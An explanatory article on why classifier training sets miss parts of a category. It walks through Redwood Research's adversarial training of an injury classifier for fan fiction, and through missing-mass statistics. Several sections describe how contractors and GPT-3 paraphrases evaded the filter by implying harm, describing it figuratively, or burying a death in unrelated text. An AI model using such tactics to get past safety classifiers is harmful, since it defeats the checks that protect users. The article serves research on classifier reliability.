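# Training-set coverage and learned concepts: why a few thousand examples may not capture a category such as violence

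## What does it mean for a training set to cover a category such as violence?

A text classifier is a program that scores passages on whether they belong to a category, such as spam, threats or descriptions of violence. Online platforms use classifiers to pick out posts for removal, and AI companies use them to screen chatbot users' requests and the chatbots' replies. Builders usually don't write the rules by hand but collect passages, label each one as belonging to the category or not, and use a learning procedure to find what separates the two groups. The labelled passages are the training set. Its coverage is how well it represents the variety of passages the classifier will score in use, and a very large training set can still have poor coverage.

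### From labelled examples to a yes or a no

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) begins with a simple method called logistic regression. A program using this method turns a passage into features, such as whether a certain word occurs in it. Each feature has a weight, positive if it is evidence for the category and negative if it is evidence against. The program adds up the weights of the features present, adds a constant, and converts the sum z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). To find good weights during training, the program scores some labelled passages, compares the scores with the labels, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

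Suppose training on stories has produced a weight of 1.5 for "knife", 2.5 for "blood" and −2 for "bread", with a constant of −3. A sentence containing "knife" and "blood" sums to 1 and scores 0.73. One containing "knife" and "bread" sums to −3.5 and scores 0.03. A sentence in which a woman slips under the surface of a lake and does not come up contains none of the three words, so it scores 0.05, the same as an empty text. Many present-day classifiers are language models trained further on labelled examples. These models learn their own features, which are far subtler than single words, but the labels still influence which features raise the score.

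Whoever deploys the classifier turns its scores into yes-or-no answers by picking a threshold and counting any score above it as "yes". *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from Google's beginners' course, gives the example of two emails that score 0.99 and 0.51 for spam. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while 0.95 sends only the first. Comparing the answers with the truth gives four counts. The counts below are invented for a set of 1,000 passages, 50 of which describe an injury.

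| | Describes an injury | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier answers "yes" | 40 (true positives) | 30 (false positives) |
| Classifier answers "no" | 10 (false negatives) | 920 (true negatives) |

Recall is the share of true members of the category that the classifier catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of its "yes" answers that are correct, here 40 of 70, or 57%. Researchers often combine the two into their harmonic mean, called F1, which is 0.67 here. Accuracy is 96%, but a program that answered "no" to everything would score 95%. In an example from Wellesley College teaching slides, a classifier meant to find passages about smell for literary scholars could be 99.99% accurate without ever finding one.

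Lowering the threshold raises recall but also produces more false positives. How low to set it depends on which mistake is worse. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe a classifier they built at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, to keep injuries out of machine-written stories. They were concerned about missed injuries, so they set their thresholds at about 0.002 and threw away any sentence that scored higher.

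### Size and coverage

A team might train a classifier on 5,000 violent passages (2,000 stabbings, 1,800 shootings and 1,200 punches) and 5,000 harmless ones. The classifier might then catch 98% of the violent passages in a new sample from the same source. This test is in-distribution, meaning its passages come from the same source as the training set and were collected the same way, so it shares the training set's gaps.

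The classifier is then used on 1,000 violent passages from elsewhere. Of these, 600 are stabbings, shootings and punches, and it catches 588. The other 400 belong to kinds absent from the training set: 100 drownings, 100 poisonings, 100 cases of neglect and 100 injuries that the text only implies. It catches 55, 40, 20 and 12 of these, respectively, so recall drops to 71.5%. Collecting another 5,000 stabbings, shootings and punches could raise recall to at most 72.7%, even if the classifier then caught all 600 passages of those kinds, unless the new examples also improved detection of the absent kinds. Collecting 100 examples of each absent kind, less than a tenth as many in total, would raise overall recall to 90.8% if recall on those kinds rose to 80%. Statisticians call the share of cases that belong to absent kinds the missing mass, and in this invented example it is 40%.

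Something similar shows up in real data. Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, coded 30,000 posts from three sites for violent threats and compared them with an older collection of YouTube comments. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on equal numbers of violent and harmless texts, so guessing would score 50%. When trained on 2,774 YouTube texts and tested on the new posts, the classifier was right 68.0% of the time. When trained and tested on the new posts, it was right 73.6% of the time, even though the balanced set of those posts held only 484, less than a fifth as many. The result for the smaller set is uncertain by about four points either way, and the two collections use somewhat different definitions of violence, so the gap is only suggestive.

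A more direct test is to add the kind of example that seems to be missing. *StepGuard* (2026) trained a guard model, a classifier that screens a language model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. The training data seemed to have too few requests with openly harmful intent, so *StepGuard* added 1,000 of them. F1 rose by 7.8 points on a benchmark of such requests, while the score on another benchmark fell by 0.2. The additions also made the training set larger, but if size alone explained the gain, one would expect some improvement on both benchmarks.

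A classifier can sometimes still handle a subtype that is missing from its training set. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed every example of four randomly chosen risk topics from a training set and then tested the classifier on those topics. On three of them, it did about as well as a classifier trained on the full set. On the fourth, copyright violation, accuracy fell to 62.2%. Perhaps the other three were more similar to the topics that remained. If so, coverage depends partly on similarity, and a training set can cover a subtype it doesn't include if its examples are close enough to that subtype.

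### The ways in which examples vary

Subtype is the easiest kind of variety to count. In the posts that Chen and colleagues coded, the mix of subtypes differed sharply between sites. Of the 158 violent posts from Parler, a right-wing microblogging service, 102 were political and one was sexual. Of the 73 violent posts from a forum for self-described "incels", two were political and eleven were sexual. Someone who gathered examples only from Parler would find almost no sexual violence, even in a large collection.

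Examples also vary in how explicit they are. In *Redwood Research's current project* (2021), Buck Shlegeris, who was then working on the Redwood classifier, describes a passage in which a narrator aims a gun at a man, fires, and in the next sentence remarks only that this had the expected effect. The classifier let it through. Chen and colleagues found that their models often missed euphemisms and coded language, and had trouble with political threats phrased as historical references, such as talk of guillotines.

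The choice of source usually fixes the genre, language and length of the examples. The Redwood examples were English fan fiction, each four sentences long and capped at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they included no newspaper reports, Spanish text or full pages. How much a gap in language matters seems to depend on the underlying model. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) derived harmfulness classifiers from widely used languages and tested them on two outside benchmarks, one multilingual and one Indonesian. The best classifier built on the model Gemma reached balanced accuracies of 0.933 and 0.902, where guessing would score 0.5. An improved classifier built on Llama reached only 0.765 and 0.713.

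The last dimension is the context around the harmful sentence. Chen and colleagues' models also had difficulty with threats inside longer, otherwise peaceful posts. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) opens with a girl who wants a chatbot's help on a school project about volcanoes. She mentions in passing that her arm is sore from the night before and that her mother's boyfriend loses his temper over her mistakes. A training set whose positive examples are all fight scenes contains no examples like this one.

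Four subtypes of violence, two degrees of explicitness, five genres and three languages already make 120 combinations, and someone who collects examples of "violence" without considering these dimensions will cover only a few. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) used a language model to write its training examples and found that it had to request finely divided subcategories, because a coarse instruction produces only a few typical cases. This method can still miss subcategories that nobody thought to list.

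### Where the category ends

Any such list depends on a decision about what counts as violence, and ordinary usage does not settle that. Ziegler and colleagues studied a narrower category, physical injury, and still needed a careful definition for their labellers. Each labeller read three sentences of a story and judged the sentence that followed. It was a positive example if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury already mentioned was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to have begun by the end of the sentence and to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death both counted as injuries.

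Fan fiction soon produced cases that this wording leaves open. In *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* (2022), the essayist Scott Alexander reports that the project's guidance on edge cases ran to eight pages. Harm to vampires, dragons, elves and werewolves counted, but harm to zombies, skeletons and AIs did not. Shlegeris adds the Terminator, which was a puzzle because it is a cyborg and the rules exempted robots, and a body of stories in which the fighters seem mindless at first but turn out to be sentient. Someone had to decide these cases, because reading more about violence would not settle them.

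Other teams have chosen different definitions, which Egal and Taskin collected from 17 safety classifiers, benchmarks and policies. OpenAI's moderation category covers content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. Microsoft's category, in its Azure service, concerns physical actions intended to hurt or damage someone or something. The nearest category in Meta's Llama Guard concerns responses that enable, encourage or endorse violent crimes, so it leaves out an ordinary murder mystery.

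Redwood and OpenAI count a man slipping on the stairs and breaking his wrist as a positive example, but Microsoft counts it as negative because nobody intended the injury. The threat "I am going to kill you" is negative for Redwood because no injury has begun. Chen and colleagues treat it as violence, following a World Health Organization definition that includes threatened force and psychological harm, but they exclude news reports of actual killings. *BingoGuard* (2025) uses a graded scale, with non-graphic journalism at the lowest level and cruelty to non-human victims higher up. *PromptGuard* (2025) includes self-harm under violence, also following the World Health Organization, while OpenAI and Microsoft put it in a separate category. The neglect in the toy case above is a gap only under some of these definitions, since the World Health Organization's mentions deprivation but Microsoft's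 requires a physical action.

An unclear definition and thin coverage can both make a classifier perform poorly on part of a category, but more data fixes only thin coverage. Everyone agrees that a drowning is an injury, so labelled drownings will help the classifier learn. If 60% of labellers count harm to vampires as violence and 40% do not, more vampire stories will reproduce that split. With the usual measure of error, the best score the classifier can learn to give such a passage is 0.6, however many examples it sees. Deciding whether harm to vampires counts would resolve the disagreement, and only then does it make sense to ask whether the training set has enough examples of it.

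Disagreement between labellers is therefore worth measuring. On Redwood's ordinary test passages, two labellers disagreed 0.39% of the time. On passages that people had deliberately rewritten to slip past the classifier, they disagreed 10.2% of the time, so a fair part of the apparent failures there involved disputed cases. Chen and colleagues report disagreement on 676 of their 30,000 posts. That is only 2.3% of the posts, but nearly three times the 243 that ended up with the label "violent". Their coders disagreed about implied threats, hypothetical threats, satire and hyperbole. Daniel Ziegler later said in episode 17 of the podcast AXRP (2022) that Redwood's definition had been too expansive. He would have preferred to judge the classifier by a strict definition of injury and train it on a broader one, so that the doubtful cases served as a safety margin.

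Without such a check, researchers can explain similar results differently. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that guard models averaged an F1 of 0.715 on hate speech and 0.273 on identity misrepresentation in the same test domain, and attributes the difference to gaps in coverage. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that five models of very different sizes all did poorly on the same three of seven categories, and attributes this to the category definitions. That result is evidence against a shortage of model capacity, but it doesn't rule out thin coverage, because the models could have the same gaps in their training data, especially when some of them learned from another model's labels.

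### Not knowing the world and not knowing the category

A classifier can miss a case even when the category is clearly defined. Alexander distinguishes two explanations, using the example of an AI trained to earn money without committing crimes. The AI might understand that murder is forbidden but not realise that food laced with arsenic kills people. Or it might understand the world well but have learned the wrong boundary for the category. If none of its training examples involved children, it could have learned not to murder adults, even though it knows that children are human. Alexander expects the first problem to go away as models improve. Greater knowledge would not obviously fix the second, because the training examples fit "never kill an adult" just as well as "never kill anyone".

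A classifier may miss an injury because it cannot infer that someone was hurt or because it draws the boundary of "injury" in the wrong place. In one of Alexander's examples from the Redwood project, Jackie must press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and in the next sentence the timer runs out. If a model cannot infer the injury, more labels for "injury" will not directly fix the problem. Shlegeris proposed distinguishing the two cases by having a story-writing model continue the passage and checking whether anyone in the continuation is hurt. After a scene in which priests aimed deadly spells at a character called Fil and "were successful", smaller models continued as if Fil were fine, and only the largest version of GPT-3 got it right. Shlegeris did not count the classifier's miss on that scene as a serious failure. After the gunshot with its expected effect,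 the story-writing model's continuation did seem to account for the injury, so the classifier's miss looks more like a boundary in the wrong place.

The method is rough. Shlegeris was unsure how often the continuations must show an injury before we can say the model understands. The continuations also come from a different model than the one that did the classifying. Ziegler and colleagues concede that they have no good formal account of what it means for a model to understand something. They suspect that many of their classifier's mistakes came from its small size. If so, those mistakes would be, in Alexander's terms, failures to understand the world.

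## What happened when a classifier was trained to catch every injury in a story?

Redwood Research began work on its injury classifier for fan fiction in 2021. Its researchers expect that powerful AI systems will sometimes be able to do irreversible harm with a single action, which makes a good average record inadequate. They therefore wanted practice at making a model avoid one kind of output every time. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the project. It used injuries in stories as a stand-in for catastrophic harm because workers without special training can recognise them and a fairly small model can do acceptably well at the task. Surge AI, the data-labelling company that supplied many of the workers, gives the target as 99.999% reliability, when 95% or 99% was usual. If that refers to recall, it allows one missed injury in 100,000.

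### A story writer and a filter

GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was given three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. Ziegler and colleagues call these four sentences a snippet. They made the classifier by further training DeBERTa V3, an existing language model with 304 million parameters, on labelled snippets. If the classifier scored the new sentence above the threshold, the system drew another, up to 100 times, and if none passed it produced nothing.

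The stories came from a 300-gigabyte archive of the website fanfiction.net. The team trained GPT-Neo on the archive's files in alphabetical order and stopped after a small part of them. Stories about Alex Rider, the teenage spy of a series of novels, come early in the alphabet. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* reports that there were about 4,300 of them, a majority of what the model read. The first three sentences of each snippet came from a wider range of the archive, but GPT-Neo wrote the fourth, which the classifier had to judge.

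Injuries are rare even in fan fiction. About 2.4% of random snippets contain one, so a random sample of 166,210 snippets would include only about 4,000 with an injury. To find more, the researchers wrote keyword rules. For example, "sliced" was a strong sign of injury if a weapon word such as "sword" appeared nearby and no food word such as "bread" did. They selected snippets whose last sentence matched a rule, replaced that sentence with one from GPT-Neo, and sent the result to the labellers. This raised the share of snippets with an injury to about 10%.

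Rules like these make examples easier to collect, but they also affect which injuries the collection contains. A rule about slicing and swords finds fights, but the collection will miss drownings and withheld medicine unless someone thinks to write rules for those too. Replacing the last sentence reduced this effect somewhat, because the rule then determined the kind of scene while GPT-Neo wrote the labelled sentence.

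More than 100 people labelled snippets "yes", "no" or "unsure", though 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Most training snippets (89%) received a single label. The team wanted a cautious classifier, so it counted "unsure" as an injury during training and settled ties in favour of the more injurious label. It also repeated the injurious snippets up to five times each to bring their number closer to the number of harmless ones.

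### Three rounds of hard cases

The classifier trained on these stories was the baseline. The team then tried to improve it with adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that a model gets wrong (the paper calls these "adversarial examples"), add them to the training set and train again.

Contractors wrote the first round of snippets by hand. A web page showed them the classifier's score as they wrote, and they could submit a snippet once its score was below 5% and they believed the snippet described an injury. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, changing names and details but keeping the events, and the team kept only the paraphrases that the classifier let through. In the third round, contractors reworded snippets that already contained an injury, using software that suggested changes. Other workers then labelled all the snippets again,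 because a snippet written to fool the classifier might no longer describe an injury. The last column below is calculated from the published shares.

| Source of training snippets | Number | Share labelled injurious | Injurious snippets, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories found with keyword rules | 166,210 | 10% | 17,000 |
| Hand-written hard cases | 1,492 | 46% | 700 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% | 2,600 |
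| Rewrites made with the software | 4,904 | 62% | 3,000 |

Redwood's baseline classifier had already learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, including about 17,000 injuries, before it was trained on 6,396 hard cases that people wrote or reworded. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, the best-known popular account, gives the figure of 6,000 for the hard cases but calls the main set only "very large", so readers can easily come away thinking that Redwood used just a few thousand examples.

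The team trained four classifiers, adding one more batch of hard cases each time. It also removed an equal number of story snippets at random, so every classifier learned from 166,210 snippets and the number of examples cannot explain any difference between the four. In the final training set, about 147,300 snippets came from the original stories and 18,910 were hard cases.

### Results on ordinary stories

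For the main test, the researchers drew 100,033 new snippets, this time without the keyword rules. Two people labelled each snippet, a third settled disagreements, and they found 2,447 injuries. At thresholds of about 0.2%, the classifier trained with added hand-written cases missed three injuries, while the baseline and the other two classifiers missed two each. Recall was therefore about 99.9%, short of the 99.999% target, although a test with 2,447 injuries is too small to confirm a rate that high.

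All these misses come from only four snippets, and in each the reader has to infer the harm. The researchers judged one of them, a remark implying that an absent character had died, to be clearly injurious. Only the last of the four classifiers caught it. The other three snippets were open to a different reading or only technically met the definition.

The share of injuries that the classifier misses is not quite the same as the share of the system's outputs that contain an injury. Suppose the classifier accepts only one in 20 continuations of an opening, because most of them are bloody. The system will try about 20 continuations before one passes, and each try is another chance for the classifier to miss an injury. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each accepted snippet by 1/p, where p is the share of continuations of its opening that the classifier accepts, so an accepted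 snippet from this opening would count 20 times. They then divided the total weight of the accepted snippets that contained an injury by the total weight of all accepted snippets.

By this estimate, the baseline let through an injury in 0.003% of outputs (uncertainty range 0 to 0.007%) and the final classifier in 0.0022% (0 to 0.0056%), compared with about 2.4% without a filter. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so three rounds of hard cases made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The true rates could be substantially higher, according to the paper, because the sample may have missed a few failures with very large weights. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" and said the lack of improvement on ordinary stories was unsurprising in hindsight.

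The low miss rate was largely due to the threshold. The team looked for the lowest one that did not noticeably harm the stories, and tested this by asking people to compare filtered and unfiltered continuations. People preferred the filtered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. At that threshold the classifier rejected about a quarter of all harmless sentences, and when it filtered GPT-Neo's output, it rejected more than half of what the model generated. This did little harm because a story can continue in many equally good ways. A platform that screens people's posts could not reject a quarter of the harmless ones and ask for replacements.

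The test also shared the peculiarities of the training data, because its last sentences came from the same generator, with the same excess of Alex Rider. The team had noticed this mistake but kept the generator, because correcting it would have meant discarding labels it had already collected. Filan asked whether the violence in *Alice in Wonderland* or in *Animorphs*, a series about children who turn into animals, might differ, giving the example of someone turning into a mushroom. Ziegler agreed that the test might cover only "a very particular kind of injuries", though he recalled that the data included some *Animorphs* stories. The miss rate of 2 in 2,447 is good evidence of how the classifier performs on snippets like those in the test, but much weaker evidence of how it performs on injuries in general.

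### Results on hard cases

The researchers next measured how long it took people to find a failure. Each day they randomly assigned every contractor one of the four classifiers without revealing which. They then divided the time spent by the number of successful rewrites. A separate pair of workers checked that each rewrite still contained an injury. With the rewriting software, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the baseline classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. In a smaller experiment without the software, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes, though the second figure was highly uncertain (31 to 67 minutes).

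Training on hard cases therefore made a difference, even though the total number of training snippets stayed the same. Later classifiers also caught more of the rewrites designed to evade earlier ones. But rewrites that evaded the final classifier evaded the earlier ones nearly as often, which suggests that most of the remaining gaps had been there from the start rather than created by training on hard cases.

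The failures that contractors found also became somewhat milder. One researcher, who did not know which classifier each snippet had fooled, rated ten snippets per classifier on a scale from 1 (no injury) to 10 (a specific injury of the greatest severity). The average fell from 6 for the baseline to 4.6 for the final classifier, though this is weak evidence because the sample was small and had a single rater. In the worst snippet that fooled the baseline, a character says outright that someone has only one hand left, whereas in the worst one that fooled the final classifier, the reader has to infer that a character's father has probably died.

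These figures depend on who was searching. Contractors had mostly produced indirect injuries. Using the same software, a Redwood researcher took about an hour to find a passage that plainly says a character dies on the spot, which the final classifier let through. The researchers had hoped never to see such a failure. Ziegler and colleagues note that the researchers used different search methods from the contractors, and so found failures that the contractors had missed in weeks of work.

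### The follow-up of September 2022

Redwood's announcement in May 2022 was optimistic, but in September Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), gave a more critical account in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He conceded that the team had fallen well short of its aim and regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had achieved. He also reported two results from quick experiments done after the paper.

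A colleague used the rewriting software for about 40 minutes and produced another example, in which a man suffers a gruesome injury and dies at once, amid text about other things. The classifier scored it 0.10%, below even the strict threshold. Redwood showed Scott Alexander several more passages of this kind, with scores between 0.03% and 0.1%. Some of them mention the injury in only a few words, but those words clearly describe someone being hurt.

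For the other result, dmz raised the threshold to 0.5, and the classifier labeled more than 99% of the validation rewrites harmless. The team had kept these rewrites out of training to check on progress, and they came from the same contractors and software as the training rewrites.

The follow-up compares this figure with the 79% of training rewrites that it says labellers marked as injurious. The paper reports 62% for the training rewrites and 67% for the validation rewrites. The follow-up's figure may be higher because the team counted snippets labelled "unsure" as injurious in training. The 67% figure is the better basis for estimating recall because it describes the validation set. It implies that about 1,010 of the 1,513 validation rewrites contained an injury. If the classifier called more than 99% of the whole set harmless, it flagged at most 15 rewrites, so its recall at a threshold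 of 0.5 was at most about 1.5%. Using 79% would make that limit slightly lower.

This result is compatible with the paper, which reports very few misses on validation snippets of the kinds that each classifier had trained on, because the paper used a threshold of about 0.2% and the follow-up used 50%. Training must have raised the scores of most injurious rewrites above 0.2%, but nearly all of them stayed below 50%. Scoring injuries above 0.2% doesn't take much understanding, since a quarter of the harmless story sentences also scored above that threshold.

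### Which of the causes were gaps in coverage?

The follow-up offers several reasons for the disappointing results and describes them as informed speculation. They do not all concern the training data.

One possible explanation is the model's size. In dmz's view, a classifier this small was not capable enough to learn much from about 6,000 hard cases, which fits the result at the 0.5 threshold fairly well. A missing tactic or subtype is unlikely to explain that failure, because the same people produced the training and validation rewrites in the same way. If the training set represented the validation rewrites reasonably well, the problem was probably the model or how the team trained it. One could check by scoring the training rewrites. Low scores would mean that the model had failed to learn even the examples it was shown, while high scores would mean that it had learned those examples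 but nothing that carried over to new ones.

The hard cases were also heavily outnumbered by ordinary stories, so the model might have learned too little from them. In an informal trial, Ziegler and colleagues repeated the hard cases three to five times, which seemed to have almost no effect. They also suspected that the model was too small, but thought a larger one would leave them in much the same position, since the best models of 2022 also failed to understand many things that people understand.

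The classifier's size is a less convincing explanation for why it missed plainly stated deaths. It caught nearly every injury in the ordinary test, which it probably couldn't have done without learning what "died" means. GPT-3, a much larger model, also got one of these passages wrong when a commenter on the follow-up asked it whether the text contained violence. The follow-up points instead to the hard cases the team collected. Most were borderline. In a typical one, a character's remark suggests that someone else's throat was cut the day before, and a reader could easily miss it. The team had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as they could while keeping an injury in the text, and the surest way to do that was to make the injury hard to notice. Obvious injuries in unusual settings were therefore rare in the training set.

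That is an unusual gap in coverage. The original stories must have contained many blatant injuries, given the keyword rules that selected them, and the hard cases contained plenty of odd wording and settings, but few examples combined the two. Listing the subtypes of injury in the data, or counting the explicit examples, would not have revealed the gap. It is less certain whether more blatant hard cases would have fixed the problem. The team had not tried it, and the follow-up lists as an open question how far training on weak attacks protects a model against stronger ones.

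Contractors also repeated themselves. Ziegler told Filan that they used "a handful of different strategies" and that there were almost certainly more to find. Surge AI had chosen people with a background in creative writing and the patience to keep trying. Their simplest ideas, such as euphemisms and double negatives, failed at once. When they found approaches that worked, such as implying the harm or describing it figuratively, they tried variations on them. This was sensible because their task was to produce failures, but it meant that the number of hard cases grew faster than their variety.

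The paraphrases made this worse. GPT-3 produced roughly eight for each hand-written original, and they make up about two thirds of the hard cases (12,514 of 18,910). Each kept its original's events and number of sentences, so the paraphrases could add variety in names, details and phrasing but added few new ways for someone to get hurt. The labellers judged that only about a fifth still described an injury. Even so, the paraphrases may have helped a little, since the time needed to find a failure rose with each successive classifier, including the first one trained on them.

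The small number of retraining rounds helped cause the repetition. The team updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the rewriting software, so a trick that fooled it in the morning would usually still work in the afternoon, and contractors had little reason to look for another. Other researchers have tried retraining in many small rounds. With that approach, the classifier might have learned each trick soon after it appeared, forcing contractors to look for new ones. The extra rounds would help by making the examples more varied, so a team that got the same variety another way might not need them.

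The last suspicion in the follow-up is that the classifier had learned what hard cases look like. Contractors and their software left traces in the rewrites, such as unusual word choices, that ordinary fan fiction lacks. Injuries appeared in 62% of the rewrites but only about 10% of the original story snippets, so signs of rewriting made an injury much more likely. A feature that predicts the label without being what makes it true is called a shortcut. If the classifier relied on one here, it could become harder to fool with the same kind of rewrite without getting any better at recognising injuries elsewhere. dmz thinks this accounts for much of the apparent gain.

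The result at the 0.5 threshold limits how strong that effect can have been. A classifier that could reliably recognise rewrites, but had no other information about them, would do best to score them all at 0.62 or higher. Repeating the injurious examples in training would raise that score. Almost all the rewrites actually scored below 0.5. A weaker effect is still possible, because a slight rise in score is enough to cross a threshold of 0.2%. The experiment without the software is slight evidence against this, because the time needed also doubled there, even though text written without the software should carry fewer of its traces. But the same contractors may have had writing habits that the classifier learned from the hand-written cases.

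A classifier that learns to recognize the odd wording of the hard cases also has a coverage problem, in its negative examples as much as its positive ones. Fixing it would require harmless passages with the same odd wording and injurious passages without it, so that the wording no longer predicted the answer. The training set included about 1,900 harmless rewrites, which reduced the classifier's reliance on the wording but did not eliminate it. The follow-up proposes retraining more often to get the missing injurious passages. Once the classifier flagged anything that looked like a rewrite, only passages indistinguishable from ordinary stories would get past it, so the next batch of hard cases would have to consist of those.

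In the follow-up, the researchers also criticize the choice of task, because a model could fail at it simply because it didn't know enough about the world. They were more interested in harm that requires competence, such as an AI system deceiving its operators. They considered counting only injuries that the text describes vividly, and training the model that wrote the stories to avoid them. This narrower definition would have removed most of the borderline cases from the count of failures, but not the unambiguous deaths.

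Redwood did not try these changes on the injury classifier. When a reader asked why, dmz replied that the changes would basically mean starting from scratch and that the team expected to learn faster from simpler tasks. According to *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, one candidate was deciding whether every bracket in a string has a partner, which a short program can check without labellers.

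## How much of a category can a sample of a given size miss?

If someone collects violent passages at random, a common subtype such as stabbings will appear almost immediately, but a rare one may not appear in thousands of examples. Missing one rare subtype does little harm because it accounts for very few cases, but there may be a great many rare subtypes, and together they can make up a sizeable part of the category.

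### The missing-mass formula

Let p_i be the probability that a random violent passage belongs to subtype i. A sample of n independent passages contains none of that subtype with probability (1 − p_i)^n, and the next passage belongs to it with probability p_i. The product is the probability that the next passage is the first of subtype i. Adding up these products over all subtypes gives the expected missing mass:

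expected missing mass = Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^n

Suppose ten common subtypes make up 90% of violent passages and 1,000 rare subtypes share the other 10% equally, so each rare subtype has a probability of 0.0001. A sample of 500 will almost certainly include all the common subtypes. For a sample of n passages, where n is at least 500, the expected share of violent passages whose subtype is missing from the sample is therefore about 0.1 × 0.9999^n.

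| Random violent passages collected | Rare subtypes seen at least once | Future cases from unseen subtypes | Future cases from subtypes seen fewer than five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 49 | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| 5,000 | 393 | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| 50,000 | 993 | 0.07% | 4.4% |

Increasing a sample from 500 to 5,000 examples reduces the missing mass by only about a third. A subtype with a probability of 0.0001 appears once in 10,000 passages on average, so a sample needs several times that many passages to contain nearly all such subtypes.

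These figures count violent passages only. In Redwood's fan fiction, 2.4% of snippets contained an injury, so finding 5,000 injuries by random sampling would mean labelling about 208,000 snippets, and finding 50,000 would mean labelling more than two million. Redwood used keyword rules to avoid labelling so many snippets, but the formula does not apply to a sample collected that way.

Berend and Kontorovich (2011) show in *The Missing Mass Problem* that a single subtype can contribute at most 1/(en) to the expected missing mass, where n is the number of examples and e is about 2.718. A subtype comes closest to this limit when its probability is about 1/n. With 1,010 subtypes and 5,000 examples, the expected missing mass therefore cannot exceed 7.4%, so the 6.1% in the example is close to the maximum. There is no such limit if the number of subtypes is unknown. If a million rare subtypes shared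 the same 10%, a sample of 50,000 would still leave 9.95% of future cases in unseen subtypes.

### Estimating the missing mass from the sample

People who collect data rarely know how many rare subtypes exist or how common each one is. They can still estimate the missing mass by dividing the number of subtypes that appear exactly once in the sample by n. The statistician I. J. Good published this method, called the Good–Turing estimate, in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces that work to Allied codebreaking.

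The estimate works because each passage in the sample can be treated as if it were drawn after all the others. Its subtype is missing from the others exactly when that subtype appears once in the full sample, so the share of such passages indicates how often the next passage will belong to a subtype not yet seen. The expected number of subtypes seen once is Σ np_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1), which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 examples.

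In the example with 5,000 passages, the expected number of rare subtypes seen exactly once is 1,000 × 5,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999^4,999, or about 303. Dividing by 5,000 gives 6.1%, which matches the formula. Someone can make this estimate from the counts without knowing that about 607 other subtypes are still unseen.

The estimate is less useful when the missing mass is very small. Suppose there is only one rare subtype, again with a probability of 0.0001. A sample of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing no example of it, in which case the estimate is zero but the true missing mass is 0.01%. There is a 30% chance of exactly one example, which makes the estimate 0.02% when the true missing mass is zero. Both errors are small in absolute terms, but they would matter to someone trying to show that a classifier misses fewer than one case in 100,000. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn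 scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that without assumptions about the probabilities, no estimator can reliably keep its error small relative to the missing mass.

Checking the estimate repeatedly during data collection creates another problem. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, consider a developer who wants to stop testing once the next session is unlikely to produce a new kind of failure. The developer could calculate an upper limit on that probability after every session and stop once it is low enough. But an upper limit that is correct 95% of the time for a sample of fixed size will sometimes be too low by chance, and repeated checks give the developer many opportunities to stop at such a moment. Someone who labels passages until new subtypes stop appearing has the same problem. Li and colleagues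 constructed a limit that holds at every point in testing at once. On a dataset of real coding sessions with AI agents, it was tighter than a Good–Turing limit meant for a single check.

### Why rare subtypes matter to accuracy

The missing mass is a share of cases, and converting it into a number of errors requires an assumption about how the classifier treats subtypes it has not seen. Feldman (2019) makes such an assumption in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* to explain why highly accurate classifiers often fit almost all of their training labels, including those of odd examples from which there seems to be nothing to learn.

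In Feldman's model, the data consist of many non-overlapping subtypes, each with a single correct label. The learner has no advance information about how common each subtype is. For at least a good share of the subtypes, it cannot predict the label well without training on an example. After training on one, it tends to give the rest of the subtype the same label it gives that example. The model's conclusions also depend on the subtypes having a long tail, in which many rare subtypes together make up a substantial share of cases.

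If the labels of unseen subtypes are completely unpredictable, the lowest possible error is the missing mass multiplied by the chance of guessing wrong. Feldman calculates this for a problem with ten possible labels and 5,000 subtypes whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. Under this law, the second most common subtype is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. The lowest possible error is about 11.3% with 10,000 examples and 1.8% with 50,000. With 25,000 subtypes and 50,000 examples, it is 10.7%, so keeping the error about the same with five times as many subtypes requires roughly five times as many examples.

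The same calculation shows how a model trained on a large dataset can work badly for some of its users. Suppose the dataset has 50,000 examples from one group and 10,000 from another, and each group has its own 5,000 subtypes. The lowest possible error is 1.8% for the larger group and 11.3% for the smaller one, even though both problems are equally hard. A test on the combined data would give an error of about 3.4%.

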